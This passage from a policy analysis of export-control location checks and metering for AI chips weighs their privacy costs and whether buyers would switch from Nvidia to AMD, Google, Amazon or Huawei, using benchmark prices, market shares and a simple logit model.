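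Metering would also expose AI developers' projects. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, and places extra duties on the developer. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would reach that total in about a month if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100. An outsider with access to the meter readings could tell roughly when the developer reached the threshold, perhaps months before it announced the model.

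Workload verification would reveal what the customer was doing, and it could also misclassify the work. Suppose a neocloud runs 1,000 jobs, of which 50 are AI training, and a classifier correctly identifies 95% of each kind. It finds 47 or 48 of the training jobs but also flags about the same number of the other 950. Customers then have to explain the flagged jobs, about half of which were never training. Some proposals go further. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses verifiable reports on the data and training techniques a developer used, which many developers treat as trade secrets.

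Cloud companies already collect much of this information. They record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing and fraud detection, as Ansari notes. A neocloud can therefore already see its tenants' usage, and tenants would lose privacy only if the records were shared beyond the neocloud. The neocloud itself would lose more privacy, because its supplier or a government might see figures that it had kept in-house.

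Several designs would limit what outsiders learn:

- A trusted third party could run the system. CSET recommends that a company certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A neocloud could then prove where its chips were without handing the records to Nvidia.
- The verifier could ask only whether a chip is outside China. IAPS's ping data show that a single server in Osaka could settle this for a chip in Tokyo, without anyone learning where in Japan the chip is.
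- Chips could check on one another. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a scheme in which neighboring systems keep confirming that they are still together. The seller learns that a batch is intact but not exactly where it is. Smugglers could defeat this by moving the whole batch.
- A meter could report only that a customer had stayed below a threshold. Ansari describes a similar proposal for cloud companies, which would track chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code.

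All of these require the buyer to trust someone. O'Gara and colleagues, who favor research on such mechanisms, warn that careless designs could let governments increase surveillance. A customer that already distrusts the US government may doubt the independence of a company certified by the Commerce Department.

### Air-gapped sites

Military laboratories, intelligence agencies and some companies with valuable secrets run air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks. The Chip Security Act would let them use audits instead of pings, but audits have become harder to do discreetly. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with the right labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald conclude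 that inspectors should physically probe the equipment to confirm it works and examine the labels for tampering. Video inspection would avoid the need for visitors but require cameras in the server room.

They also suggest that officials could pick a few chips at random and require the owner to ship them within 24 to 48 hours to a US embassy or another approved office. This would be a small disruption for most data centers. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. But a defense laboratory may have rules against letting hardware leave the building, especially for a foreign government's embassy.

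Nvidia's November 2026 requirement probably covers few air-gapped sites, since neoclouds normally rent out chips over the internet. A rule for every exported chip would affect many more.

### Would location checks lead to workload checks?

Supporters of location checks have given buyers some reason to fear that the checks would lead to further controls. The 2024 IAPS paper says that regulators who couldn't confirm a chip's location might use "region locking" to disable it or limit its capabilities, and compares this to printers that reject cartridges from other regions. The unsigned design paper suggests that chips could slow down or switch off after failed checks, once thorough testing has shown the system to be accurate and secure.

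Officials also have a practical reason to want workload checks, because a location report can't show who is using a chip or for what. If they succeed in stopping smuggling, they may next want to know about remote users. Avellar and Grunewald treat location, user and use as separate things to verify, and propose ways to do each within about a year.

The text of the Chip Security Act only partly supports the claim. In every version from the first to the June 2026 text, the initial requirement covered only a chip's location or whether it had been diverted. The June text also covers other methods, but only those that show whether a chip has been diverted. The workload verification that ITI objected to in March would fit that category poorly, because a chip can train the same model in Malaysia or in China.

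Later drafts also let Commerce decide whether to require stronger mechanisms. This is weak evidence of how officials would use that power, because the Act has not yet become law and they have had no existing requirement that they could expand.

Nvidia's own conduct is less reassuring. Its location service went from optional to compulsory for foreign neoclouds within a year, though Nvidia did not extend it to checking workloads. Buyers who want a promise that the feature won't change need to get it from Nvidia.

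A chipmaker might have commercial reasons to expand its use of governance features. O'Gara and colleagues note that companies could use them to enforce their own terms of service, such as by stopping customers from using cheaper gaming GPUs for large-scale AI training. A buyer who isn't worried about the US government might still object to a supplier that could see how its customers use their chips and charge them accordingly.

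The technology limits how far expansion could go for chips already in use. Reading the H100's existing counters requires only software, so an update could add simple metering. A tamper-resistant meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and about four more years to spread widely. GPUs bought today are unlikely to have such a meter, but replacements bought in five years might.

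Location checks also do little to make strong metering possible, because the difficult step is building a guarantee processor, and a ping system doesn't provide one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding location verification to a chip that already has this processor would probably take less than a year. It adds that a strong version of the processor would make location checks unnecessary, because regulators could govern the chip remotely wherever it was.

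Cloud companies could also check workloads without any feature on the chip. CSIS warns that on-chip enforcement could erode trust in American technology, but in the same paper it recommends that cloud companies verify and monitor high-risk AI workloads. A buyer that rents from an American cloud company could face those checks whether the chips came from Nvidia, AMD or Google, even if it had refused location checks.

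Even a small risk of later restrictions can cost a buyer more than the servers. Suppose a neocloud buys $100 million of GPUs, expects them to lose value evenly over five years, and fears that somebody will disable them after two. If that happened, it would lose $60 million. If the location feature raises the chance of this by one percentage point, the expected cost is $600,000, more than twice the $250,000 that the neocloud would pay under the high CSIS estimate if the bill were split across a million chips. If the feature doesn't change the chance at all, perhaps because Nvidia could already send a harmful update, the expected cost is zero. Nobody has good data for choosing between those numbers, so sensible buyers could reach very different totals.

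### Which features buyers would barely notice

A buyer running an ordinary commercial data center would barely notice occasional pings to check which country its chips are in, if the records go to someone the buyer trusts and false alarms are rare. Avellar and Grunewald rate this kind of location check "Not Invasive". They rate on-site inspections "Invasive" and audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to their customers "Relatively Invasive".

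The view doesn't extend to air-gapped sites, or to metering and workload verification whose results are sent off-site. Software-based versions of these might be as cheap and quick as pings, but a supplier or a government would learn things from them that many businesses work hard to keep private. The price and speed of a kill switch hardly matter, since buyers mainly care who can use it. Buyers who think a location check will turn into one of these features will judge it by that feature, however cheap and fast the ping is.

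## What it costs a buyer to leave Nvidia

A buyer that leaves Nvidia pays once to move its software and retrain its staff, and then pays whatever its work costs on the new chips. In late 2026 some buyers would save money by moving, while others would pay several times as much for the same work. The difference depends on the chip they choose, the AI models they run and how many engineers they have.

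### Market shares

Estimates of Nvidia's share run from about 60% to 90%, mostly because they count different things. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, gives Nvidia about 90% of the accelerator market. Koh's *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (2026) cites industry estimates of around 80% for high-end data-center chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about 60%. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* attributes 65.5% of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025 to Nvidia, about 22% to Google, 5% each to AMD and Amazon, and 3% to Huawei.

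The higher figures probably leave out most of the chips that Google and Amazon make for their own data centers. Nvidia also charges more per unit of computing power than its rivals, so its share of revenue is larger than its share of computing power. A buyer leaving Nvidia can't count on access to all of the remaining third of the world's supply, because Google keeps many of its chips for itself.

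In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centers, more than twice as much as a year earlier. AMD, the second-largest GPU maker, had also doubled its data-center revenue, but only to $6.7 billion in its latest quarter as of an August report by 财联社. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-center revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's securities filing. The other $47.5 billion came from AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises, whose purchases had almost tripled in a year. This second group includes the foreign neoclouds that now have to run Fleet Intelligence.

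### Price and performance

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis publishes InferenceX, an open benchmark for inference (running a finished model to answer queries). It estimates what it costs to process a million tokens (word fragments) on each chip. One version, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), replays 393 recorded sessions of an AI coding assistant, with long inputs and many turns, because such work now dominates inference.

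They found AMD's MI355X competitive with Nvidia's B200 on some models and uncompetitive on others. On one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two chips were close on performance per dollar until August 21, when new software put the B200 ahead. On another, GLM 5.3, Nvidia was up to five times as cost-efficient at high speeds with the open-source software that many customers use. Even if AMD's chips had been free, power and hosting for them would have cost a customer more per token than Nvidia's chips, power and hosting combined.

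The gap can also close quickly. SemiAnalysis' dashboard *Agentic inference costs* showed Nvidia's B200 and AMD's MI355X almost level in cost on GLM in November 2026. The B200's cost had fallen 53% since early October, while the MI355X's had risen 7%. These changes imply that in early October AMD's chip cost less than half as much as Nvidia's ($0.026 against about $0.062). Costs shifted this much with no change in the chips themselves, so one month's benchmark is a poor basis for choosing hardware for the next five years.

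Google's chips look better. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) ran the Qwen3.5 model on Google's seventh-generation TPU. At 100 tokens per second per user, the TPU cost 19% less per token than Nvidia's B200 and 34% less than the newer B300. It was usually slower than Nvidia's chips, but its lower hourly cost more than made up for that.

That test had every chip calculate with 8-bit numbers, though. Nvidia's chips can run faster, with some loss of quality, by using 4-bit numbers, which this TPU doesn't support natively. Nvidia also sells the GB300 NVL72, a rack that connects 72 GPUs closely enough to share one large job. In the middle of the speed range, the rack gave about 30% more performance per dollar than the TPUs, whose software for splitting up jobs wasn't ready for outside customers.

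The widest gap is between that rack and AMD's chip. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* shows the Nvidia rack processing tokens at about an eighth of the cost.

| Model and date | Nvidia chip, cost per million tokens | Rival chip, cost per million tokens | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, September 2026 | B200, $0.222 | Google TPUv7, $0.181 | Google, by 19% |
| GLM 5.3, November 2026 | B200, $0.029 | AMD MI355X, $0.028 | AMD, by 3% |
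| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, November 2026 | B300, $0.001 | AMD MI355X, $0.003 | Nvidia, by about two-thirds |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August 2026 | GB300 NVL72, $0.006 | AMD MI355X, $0.049 | Nvidia, by 88% |

The rows use different tasks and speeds, so only the two prices within a row are comparable.

All of the Nvidia chips in the table are from the Blackwell generation, and Nvidia is already shipping its successor, Vera Rubin. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) estimated that Rubin would cut the GB200 rack's cost per token by a third at ordinary speeds and by two-thirds at very high ones. They relied on early tests by CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, and had not verified its numbers. Google and AMD also have new chips coming. In the TPU study, Ibarra and his coauthors expect Google's next inference chip, which handles 4-bit numbers, to compete with Rubin.

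Nvidia is also getting faster at delivering new systems. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that hyperscalers got Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. Nvidia raised its growth forecast on that call, which followed Huang's resignation as chief executive in November 2026. Kerravala thinks Nvidia's lead depends less on its chips than on the systems, software and supply chain around them.

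InferenceX doesn't measure training, in which thousands of chips may have to exchange data constantly and one slow link can hold up the rest. For training, the best evidence is which chips developers use for it. Anthropic uses its Google TPUs mainly for training, according to the TPU study, so a leading developer evidently finds them good enough, though that is little evidence about AMD's chips.

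Amazon's Trainium chips are harder to compare on cost because SemiAnalysis's published cost lists leave them out. In Trainium's favor, the Rubin study reports that messages between Blackwell chips take several times as long as messages between Trainium chips or TPUs. Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, so Amazon has at least one demanding customer.

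### CUDA and its alternatives

A company that builds its products on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, ties its code to Nvidia's chips. Koh calls switching a hassle, even when the rival hardware is cheaper or faster.

How hard it is to leave Nvidia depends on how much chip-specific code a company's programmers write. Many write in PyTorch, a general AI programming framework, and serve their models with open-source programs such as vLLM and SGLang. These tools use kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic and need tuning for each type of chip. A company that never writes its own kernels may be able to change chips without rewriting much code, provided somebody else has written good ones for the new chip.

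Software that runs a new model well is usually ready for Nvidia's chips first. When Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model, came out in 2026, AMD's chip could handle short queries the same day. But Quilici and colleagues found it completely unusable for long coding sessions with the vLLM serving program in the first week. Nvidia had trouble too, because the model was too big for a single B200 server, and for a while AMD's chip was faster. Later, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* showed AMD beating even Nvidia's GB300 rack on performance per dollar at some response times, but only with AMD's own serving program, ATOM. Quilici and colleagues write that most AI labs don't want to use ATOM in production because it lacks too many features.

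Google is trying to make it easier to switch to its TPUs. Outside customers who ran PyTorch models on TPUs used to depend on a layer that translated the models into JAX, Google's own framework. A new system, TorchTPU, lets PyTorch treat a TPU as an ordinary device. It was in private testing in September 2026, and Google planned to open it to everyone in October. Kernels still have to be written specifically for TPUs.

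Buyers who stay with Nvidia have to rewrite kernels too. Kernels written for Hopper don't run on Blackwell, the next generation, so engineers had to start again. They can reuse Blackwell kernels on Rubin, but Feynman, due in 2028, will probably require a lot of rewriting, according to the Rubin study. Leaving could therefore cost a company that writes its own kernels less in 2028 than in 2026, because it would have to do much of the rewriting even if it stayed.

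CUDA also benefits from familiarity, because people who already know Nvidia's tools are easier to hire. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips that researchers name in open papers. Nvidia still dominates, although mentions of AMD's chips rose from 251 to 472 in a year and mentions of Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213.

### Developers and neoclouds

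Large developers can spread the cost of switching over many chips. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is buying 400,000 chips at $25,000 each, and that 200 engineers costing $500,000 each a year would need two years to move its software. The engineers would cost $200 million, or 2% of the $10 billion it is spending on chips. A startup buying 1,000 chips at the same price might need only ten engineers for one year, but they would cost $5 million, or 20% of its chip budget.

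A neocloud that switches from Nvidia to AMD risks losing tenants, because they own most of the software. Every tenant with CUDA code has to port that code to AMD's chips or rent from another neocloud, and renting elsewhere is usually easier.

Rental prices give some idea of what it costs to leave Nvidia. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) found that in July 2026 AMD's MI355X rented on demand for an average of $4.71 an hour, 40% less than the $7.80 for Nvidia's B200. The gap in the cost of owning the chips is much smaller. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* lists $1.50 an hour for the MI355X, 13% less than the $1.73 for the B200.

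A neocloud that rents out a B200 at those prices keeps $6.07 an hour after its costs, compared with $3.21 for an AMD MI355X, so choosing AMD would lose it $2.86 an hour. The highest cost estimate for location checks, $635 per chip over five years, is about 1.5 cents an hour. AMD would become the better choice only if tenants disliked the checks enough to push rents for Nvidia chips down by more than a third.

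These figures overstate the gap. The ownership costs are for hyperscalers, which buy in bulk, and tenants on long contracts normally pay less than the on-demand price. But even a tenth of the gap would be about 20 times the cost of the checks.

Tenants pay much more for Nvidia chips, which is a little odd given Signal65's tests. On three models, AMD's chip produced between 1.4 and 2.2 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's, though the tests ran on TensorWave, an AMD-focused cloud. Some tenants presumably have code that only runs well on Nvidia, or use models that run badly on AMD. Others may not want to spend weeks testing whether AMD would work for them. TensorWave's existence shows that some tenants will rent AMD chips, and a neocloud whose customers mostly run popular open models could probably switch for less than these averages suggest.

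### Orders that have already moved

Several of the largest buyers have already placed big orders elsewhere. Google used to reserve its TPUs for itself and its cloud customers, but by November 2025 it had begun selling them outright, and SemiAnalysis named Anthropic and Meta as large customers. Anthropic committed to more than a million TPUs, buying around 400,000 and renting the rest through Google's cloud. OpenAI has developed a chip called Jalapeño with the chip designer Broadcom. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning a Jalapeño costs $1.47 an hour, 15% less than a B200, but this comparison doesn't account for how much work each chip does in that hour.

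财联社 reports several reasons buyers are looking beyond Nvidia. Hyperscalers are building data centers faster than the supply of chips is growing, so they need other sources. AI developers want to depend less on a single supplier. Nvidia also charges about $30,000 for a high-end chip, roughly 75% of which is gross margin, and buyers would like to avoid a monopoly. Location checks and usage metering aren't among the reported reasons. These deals came before Nvidia announced its compulsory checks, so the checks can't have prompted them.

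They do show that demand can move, and they make later moves easier. Once Anthropic's models run well on TPUs, Anthropic can shift its next order from Nvidia to Google without repeating most of the engineering. The buyers best placed to do this are also the biggest. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that they accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from flagship AI chips in 2023–2025. Google owned the most computing power, mainly because of its TPUs.

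However, a buyer can add a second supplier and still rely heavily on Nvidia, as Google and Amazon do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes OpenAI as using mainly Nvidia chips, mostly through long-term contracts that keep each chip in its fleet for years. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia as extending its dominance of training further into inference. Even a buyer that decided to leave today would move only its new orders and keep using its Nvidia chips until they wore out or the contract ended.

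### When a buyer would switch

A buyer switches when the burden of the feature is greater than Nvidia's advantage plus the switching cost spread over the period of use:

burden per year > Nvidia's advantage per year + switching cost ÷ years of use

Nvidia's advantage is how much more the same work would be worth to the buyer, after running costs, on Nvidia's chips than on the best rival's. The burden of a governance feature includes anything the buyer would pay to avoid the feature, such as the expected cost of later restrictions.

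Suppose Nvidia's chips have no advantage over a rival's for either the large developer above or the startup, and each buyer would use the chips for five years. Switching would cost the developer $500 per chip, or $100 a year, and the startup $5,000 per chip, or $1,000 a year. Under the high CSIS estimate, location checks would cost each of them about $13 a year per chip if the system covered a million chips, and $127 if it covered only 100,000. Only the developer would switch, and only at $127, because that is the one case where the checks cost more than leaving.

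Nvidia's advantage can also be negative. If the rival's chips were worth $90 a year more to the developer than Nvidia's, the developer would still stay without the feature, because switching costs $100 a year. But it would be only $10 from leaving, so a $13 burden would be enough to make it switch. A trivial feature can therefore move some orders, but only from buyers who were already close to leaving. No published cost estimate comes close to the neocloud's loss of $2.86 an hour, or about $25,000 a year on a chip in constant use.

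### An illustrative calculation

Economists often use a logit model to estimate how a market divides between competing products. It assumes that buyers' tastes vary, so only the few who were nearly indifferent between products switch after a small price rise. The inputs below are assumptions chosen to show how the result changes as they vary, and the result isn't a forecast.

Suppose Nvidia has 80% of the market, so the odds of a buyer choosing it are 4 to 1. Suppose also that a 1% price rise cuts its sales by about 1% (an own-price elasticity of −1). In a logit model, this elasticity equals −k × (1 − share), where k measures how strongly buyers respond to price, so k is 5. A burden that buyers weigh like a 1% price rise multiplies the odds by e^(−5 × 0.01), or 0.951. The odds fall to 3.80 to 1, and Nvidia's share falls from 80% to 79.2%.

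| Burden as a percentage of the price | Nvidia's share | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (high CSIS estimate, 1 million chips) | 79.8% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 79.2% | 0.8 |
| 2.5% (high CSIS estimate, 100,000 chips) | 77.9% | 2.1 |
| 5.75% | 75.0% | 5.0 |

Even if the feature cost nothing, Nvidia's share would fall 5 points, to 75%, if Nvidia buyers who account for 5% of all demand refused it at any price and left. An ordinary burden would have to be almost 6% of the price to reduce Nvidia's share as much, which is more than twice the worst case for location checks. Buyers who refuse outright therefore matter more than the average burden, unless they make up less than about 1% of demand.

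The result doesn't depend much on the elasticity. A profit-maximizing seller sets its margin, as a fraction of the price, to one divided by the size of the elasticity. Nvidia's margin of about 75% would imply an elasticity of roughly −1.3, and Nvidia would then lose about 1.1 points from the 1% burden. The elasticity would have to be close to −6 for Nvidia to lose as much from that burden as from the refusers.

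The assumption about refusers matters far more. The assumed 5% would be one-sixteenth of Nvidia's sales, or $6.7 billion a quarter at the latest figures, as much as AMD's data-center business took in. A few defense ministries and hospitals wouldn't add up to that, but a large national computing program might, or a group of neoclouds whose tenants all had the same objection.

### What Nvidia could do about its prices

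Nvidia could compensate buyers for the burden by charging them less. If its gross margin is about 75% and its nearest rival's is about 20 points lower, as 财联社 reports, it could cut prices by roughly 44% before its margin fell to the rival's level.

Nvidia probably wouldn't offer every buyer a discount. In the example, a 1% burden costs Nvidia 1% of its sales, or about $1.1 billion of revenue a quarter. Its gross profit falls by only $0.8 billion, because it no longer has to make those chips. Cutting all its prices by 1% would reduce gross profit by the full $1.1 billion, so it makes more sense to discount only for the buyers most likely to leave. If a foreign neocloud with a $200 million order threatened to go to AMD, a 5% discount would cost Nvidia $10 million and save about $140 million of gross profit.

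Nvidia has less room to discount than it did. It expects its gross margin to slip to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led it to revise its pricing strategy for the following fiscal year. A discount also would not keep buyers who refuse outright, so it would offset only the smaller of the two losses in the example.

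### How shortages hide departures

As long as buyers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, partly because advanced packaging and memory are scarce, Nvidia can lose customers without losing sales. Suppose it can make 100,000 chips in a quarter and has orders for 130,000. If buyers who dislike the location checks cancel orders for 10,000, Nvidia still sells 100,000, and other buyers get their chips sooner.

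Nvidia's total revenue can grow even when it loses a whole national market, as it has with China. Its forecast of $130 billion for the quarter ending in January assumes no sales of data-center computing chips there, but is still well above the $115.8 billion of the quarter before. Nvidia lost China mainly because of government restrictions, not because buyers disliked a feature.

If buyers were leaving Nvidia, waiting times, canceled orders and rental prices would show it before Nvidia's revenue did. Rivals' customer lists would too, if they named buyers who had previously used only Nvidia.

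Shortages make leaving harder for now, because a buyer that gives up its place in Nvidia's queue may have to join another. AMD would need to double its data-center business to serve all the refusers in the example. But shortages also push large buyers to get their software working on several kinds of chip, which makes it easier for them to leave later.

Nvidia has raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. If supply catches up with demand while Nvidia still has to honor those commitments, each lost customer will mean a lost sale, and Nvidia will have a much stronger reason to offer discounts.

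## Whether a rival without the features is available

A buyer able to leave Nvidia must still find a supplier whose chips are for sale, lack the feature, and will probably continue to lack it. For most foreign buyers, AMD comes closest, at least until Congress acts. Google and Amazon mostly rent out their chips and already know where those chips are. Huawei has few chips to spare for export, and European and Israeli companies sell no close substitute for an Nvidia data-center GPU.

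### AMD

AMD does not seem to offer anything like Fleet Intelligence, or to have announced a matching requirement in the five days after Nvidia announced its own. AMD's management software shows the operator each GPU's temperature, power draw and utilization, but the operator keeps those readings.

AMD could probably add location checks without redesigning its chips. AMD's *Helping Secure GPUs That Advance AI* describes the company's work on confidential computing for Instinct, its line of data-center accelerators. Confidential computing normally requires a chip that can sign a statement about its software. Such a chip should also be able to sign its reply to a ping, so AMD would mainly need new firmware and some servers to send the pings.

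AMD has said little about whether it wants to offer chips without the features. CSIS observed in 2025 that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had neither endorsed the Chip Security Act nor openly opposed it. AMD's lobbying report for the last quarter of that year (AMD 2026) lists the bill among the subjects the company raised with Congress, the Commerce Department, the White House and other agencies. The report doesn't give AMD's position, and US disclosure rules don't require it to. AMD can also let its trade association, the SIA, argue in public on its behalf.

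Buying AMD chips has not always prevented the US government from tracking them. Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, relayed a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. Most of the trackers were in the packaging, but some were inside the servers. Nvidia said it didn't install secret tracking devices in its products, while AMD declined to comment, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The trackers aren't evidence of AMD's own practices, but a buyer worried about US government tracking would have as much reason to worry about an AMD server as an Nvidia one.

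AMD's chips are also hard to get. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told journalists in Taipei in October that demand exceeded supply even though the company had increased its output that year (Stan 2026, *AMD's chief says demand is outrunning supply*). She expected demand to stay very high for years and said AMD would raise supply substantially in 2027.

If a tenth of what Nvidia's customers outside the hyperscalers spend on its data-center products moved to AMD, AMD would gain $4.75 billion a quarter, or 71% of its data-center revenue in the quarter it reported in August. That revenue includes ordinary server processors, so AMD's accelerator business would have to grow by more than 71%. One neocloud could switch to AMD in 2027 if it ordered early, but a large group of them couldn't.

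### What US law covers

US export rules sort AI chips by performance, whoever makes them. The main measure, total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. A data-center chip that scores 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled category. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, AMD's MI300X about 20,900 and Google's seventh-generation TPU about 36,900.

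Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule that took effect on November 19, shows that switching American suppliers does little for some buyers. The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. If a Malaysian neocloud turned down Fleet Intelligence and ordered from AMD instead, AMD would need a license to ship the chips, just as Nvidia would. The applicant must state who will use the chips and where, and officials can attach conditions to their approval.

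By contrast, Nvidia and AMD normally don't need a license to supply a Dutch neocloud with no Chinese parent and no large Chinese tenants. Buying from AMD would let the neocloud avoid regular location reports without requiring a license application instead. AMD's lack of a tracking tool is therefore most useful to buyers in countries where the US government worries least about smuggling.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI350X both need a license if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer itself is. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore can't avoid the requirement by switching from Nvidia to AMD.

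Under the November rule, whether a supplier needs a license also depends on who rents the chips. It needs one to supply a data center that it knows will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or certain other countries. That equals about 760 H100s or 570 MI300Xs. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit can apply across several linked data centers, and that a later change in how they use the chips can trigger it. A neocloud with many Chinese tenants must therefore track who owns them and how much computing they use. This is a rough form of usage metering, and AMD's customers have to do it too.

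License records can also become public. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under export-control law to release information about license applications to export Nvidia and AMD AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The release concerned only China, but it would trouble any buyer who assumed that officials would keep such information private.

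Switching to AMD works for a neocloud that only wants to keep its records from Nvidia, as long as AMD doesn't start collecting the same data. It does almost nothing for a defense ministry that doesn't want to depend on decisions in Washington, because the US government can restrict AMD's exports, and any support or updates the rules cover, as easily as Nvidia's.

The Chip Security Act would also eventually stop the neocloud from buying AMD chips without a location check. If Congress passes it in December 2026 and Commerce takes the full year that the June text allows, the first requirement would come around the end of 2027. It wouldn't apply to chips already delivered, so a Dutch neocloud that received AMD chips in the autumn of 2027 might run them until 2032 without any location check, provided it didn't sell them and AMD didn't introduce its own check. AMD expects to have many more chips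 to sell in 2027, so that year may be the best opportunity for buyers who dislike Fleet Intelligence to choose AMD instead.

### Google and Amazon

Google tracked the location of its chips long before Nvidia required location tracking. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) cites two people with direct knowledge who said Google tracked its in-house AI chips, and others in its data centers, for security. Google did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

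This tracking hardly matters to a customer who rents the chips, because Google installed them and, like any cloud company, already records who uses them. The same is true of Amazon and its Trainium chips.

A German hospital could rent Nvidia chips from a Dutch neocloud or TPUs from Google. If it chose the neocloud, the neocloud would see its usage and Nvidia would learn where the neocloud's chips are. Google alone would see both the usage and the location, and it is an American company. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, can require American cloud companies to hand over customer data they control, even if they store it abroad. A hospital that left the neocloud because it feared the US government would therefore probably be worse off with Google. It would be better off only if it objected to Nvidia itself.

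American clouds have an advantage in supply. Morrison Foerster explains that the new license requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries doesn't apply to qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, although the exporter must report those shipments. Google could therefore expand a data center in Malaysia without waiting for the license that a local neocloud would need. Some Malaysian customers may rent from Google because of this advantage, rather than to avoid location checks.

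Buying TPUs would give a customer more privacy than renting them. Reuters' sources were describing chips in Google's own data centers, so their account doesn't show that Google tracks the TPUs it sells. But Google's known large customers, Anthropic and Meta, are both American companies that buy on a huge scale. A Dutch neocloud that wanted 5,000 TPUs would first have to persuade Google to sell to a potential cloud competitor.

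Since December 2025, Amazon has offered to install its equipment, including Trainium chips, in a customer's own building. A government could keep the machines in its own country this way, but Amazon would still run them.

### Huawei and other Chinese makers

Huawei is the most serious candidate for a buyer who wants to be free of both American suppliers and American law. Its chips don't send reports to Nvidia or the US Commerce Department. The buyer would still have to decide whether to trust Huawei, because a 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to support the state's intelligence work. Several American allies have kept Huawei out of their mobile networks for such reasons.

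Huawei's individual chips are much slower than Nvidia's. The Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly a third of what an Nvidia B200 does. Huawei announced that the Ascend 950, due in 2026, will perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with about 4,500 trillion for the B200.

Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip system had 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack but used 3.9 times the electricity. A customer would therefore need about 2.3 times as much electricity to do the same amount of computing, assuming it could keep both systems equally busy. A Gulf state with cheap energy might accept that if it valued independence from Washington. Most commercial data center operators would find it hard to justify,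 especially those already short of power.

Even a buyer who accepted the performance might not get the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. At the 910C's speed, 200,000 chips have the raw computing power of about 70,000 B200s. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to about 210,000 B200s. For comparison, Anthropic alone has committed to more than a million of Google's TPUs.

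Kessler had a reason to give a low number, because it suggested that his controls were working. But Huawei made up about 3% of the AI computing power shipped in late 2025, which also suggests that its output is low. Chinese companies can't legally buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so they compete with foreign customers for Huawei's.

Huawei's known attempts to sell abroad have been small. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand older Ascend 910B chips to potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed a sale. Two months earlier, a Malaysian deputy minister had announced that Malaysia would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026, but her office withdrew the statement within about a day. These cases suggest that a government's interest does not reliably lead to deliveries, though Huawei may have sold more chips since.

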